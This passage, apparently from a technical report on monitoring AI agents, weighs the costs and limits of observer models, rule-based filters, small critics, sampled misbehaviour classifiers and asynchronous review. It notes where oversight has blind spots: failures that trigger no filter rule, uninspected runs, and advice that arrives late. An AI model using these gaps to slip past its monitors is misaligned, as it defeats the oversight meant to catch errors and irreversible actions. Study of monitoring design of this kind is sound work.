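The separate rates are less reliable than this result suggests, because an agent's outcomes vary between runs even without an observer. If every task had a 10.7% chance of success, running the agent again would "recover" 10.7% of the failures and "disrupt" 89.3% of the successes. Much of the measured recovery and disruption could be luck. The overall change in success doesn't have this bias, but 50 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. If the outcome changed on ten of them, the standard error would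 be about six points, which is small enough to detect a collapse like MiniMax's but too large to detect a typical gain. To measure the two rates, a developer can split each run at the moment of intervention, as in the Sentry experiment, but continue several copies with the intervention and several without it.

The money spent on an observer could instead pay for a second attempt. On HotPotQA, an observer that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have raised success by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better answer would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. This would double the agent's cost and require a perfect judge, but a second attempt cannot disrupt a run that is going well.

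### Cheaper observers and what they give up

A filter that uses little compute, like the rules in SupervisorAgent, can control when the observer is called. The observer then can't detect a failure that triggers none of the rules. If the filter flags 60% of failures and the observer recognises 80% of those, together they detect 48% of failures. The filter also reduces false rejections, because the observer doesn't check the correct runs that the filter passes. A filter may therefore be worthwhile for a strong agent even if it misses many failures.

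Inspecting only a random sample of runs lowers the cost and the benefit in the same proportion, so each additional solved task costs as much as before. Sampling is more useful for measurement. Meta's team ran the misbehaviour classifiers described in *Wink* on 10% of daily traffic, or about 8,000 runs. A sample of that size can estimate a 29% problem rate to within about one percentage point, apart from the classifiers' own errors.

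A small critic can be adequate for a narrow job. Vasudev and colleagues trained one with 0.6 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter version predicted failure no better, probably because both learned from the same limited data. But a critic that outputs only a probability gives the agent nothing specific to repair, so the agent may fix few of the failures the critic detects. A small general-purpose model may detect few failures in the first place, as Llama-3.1-8B did in the mathematics experiment.

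Developers can also reduce the cost of rereading, because some model providers charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier prompt. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, the critic's model cost $0.30 per million new input tokens and $0.06 per million repeated ones. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and grows by 1,000 tokens per step. An observer that rereads the whole run so far every five steps processes 1.05 million tokens, which costs about $0.31 at the full price and $0.09 with the discount. One review at the end would cost $0.03, but it would come too late to stop the agent from wasting steps.

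Running an observer asynchronously reduces waiting time but not token use. Its advice arrives later, which may lower the repair rate, and it can't reliably stop an irreversible action. A developer could run most inspections asynchronously and make the agent wait only before actions such as sending a payment or deleting files.
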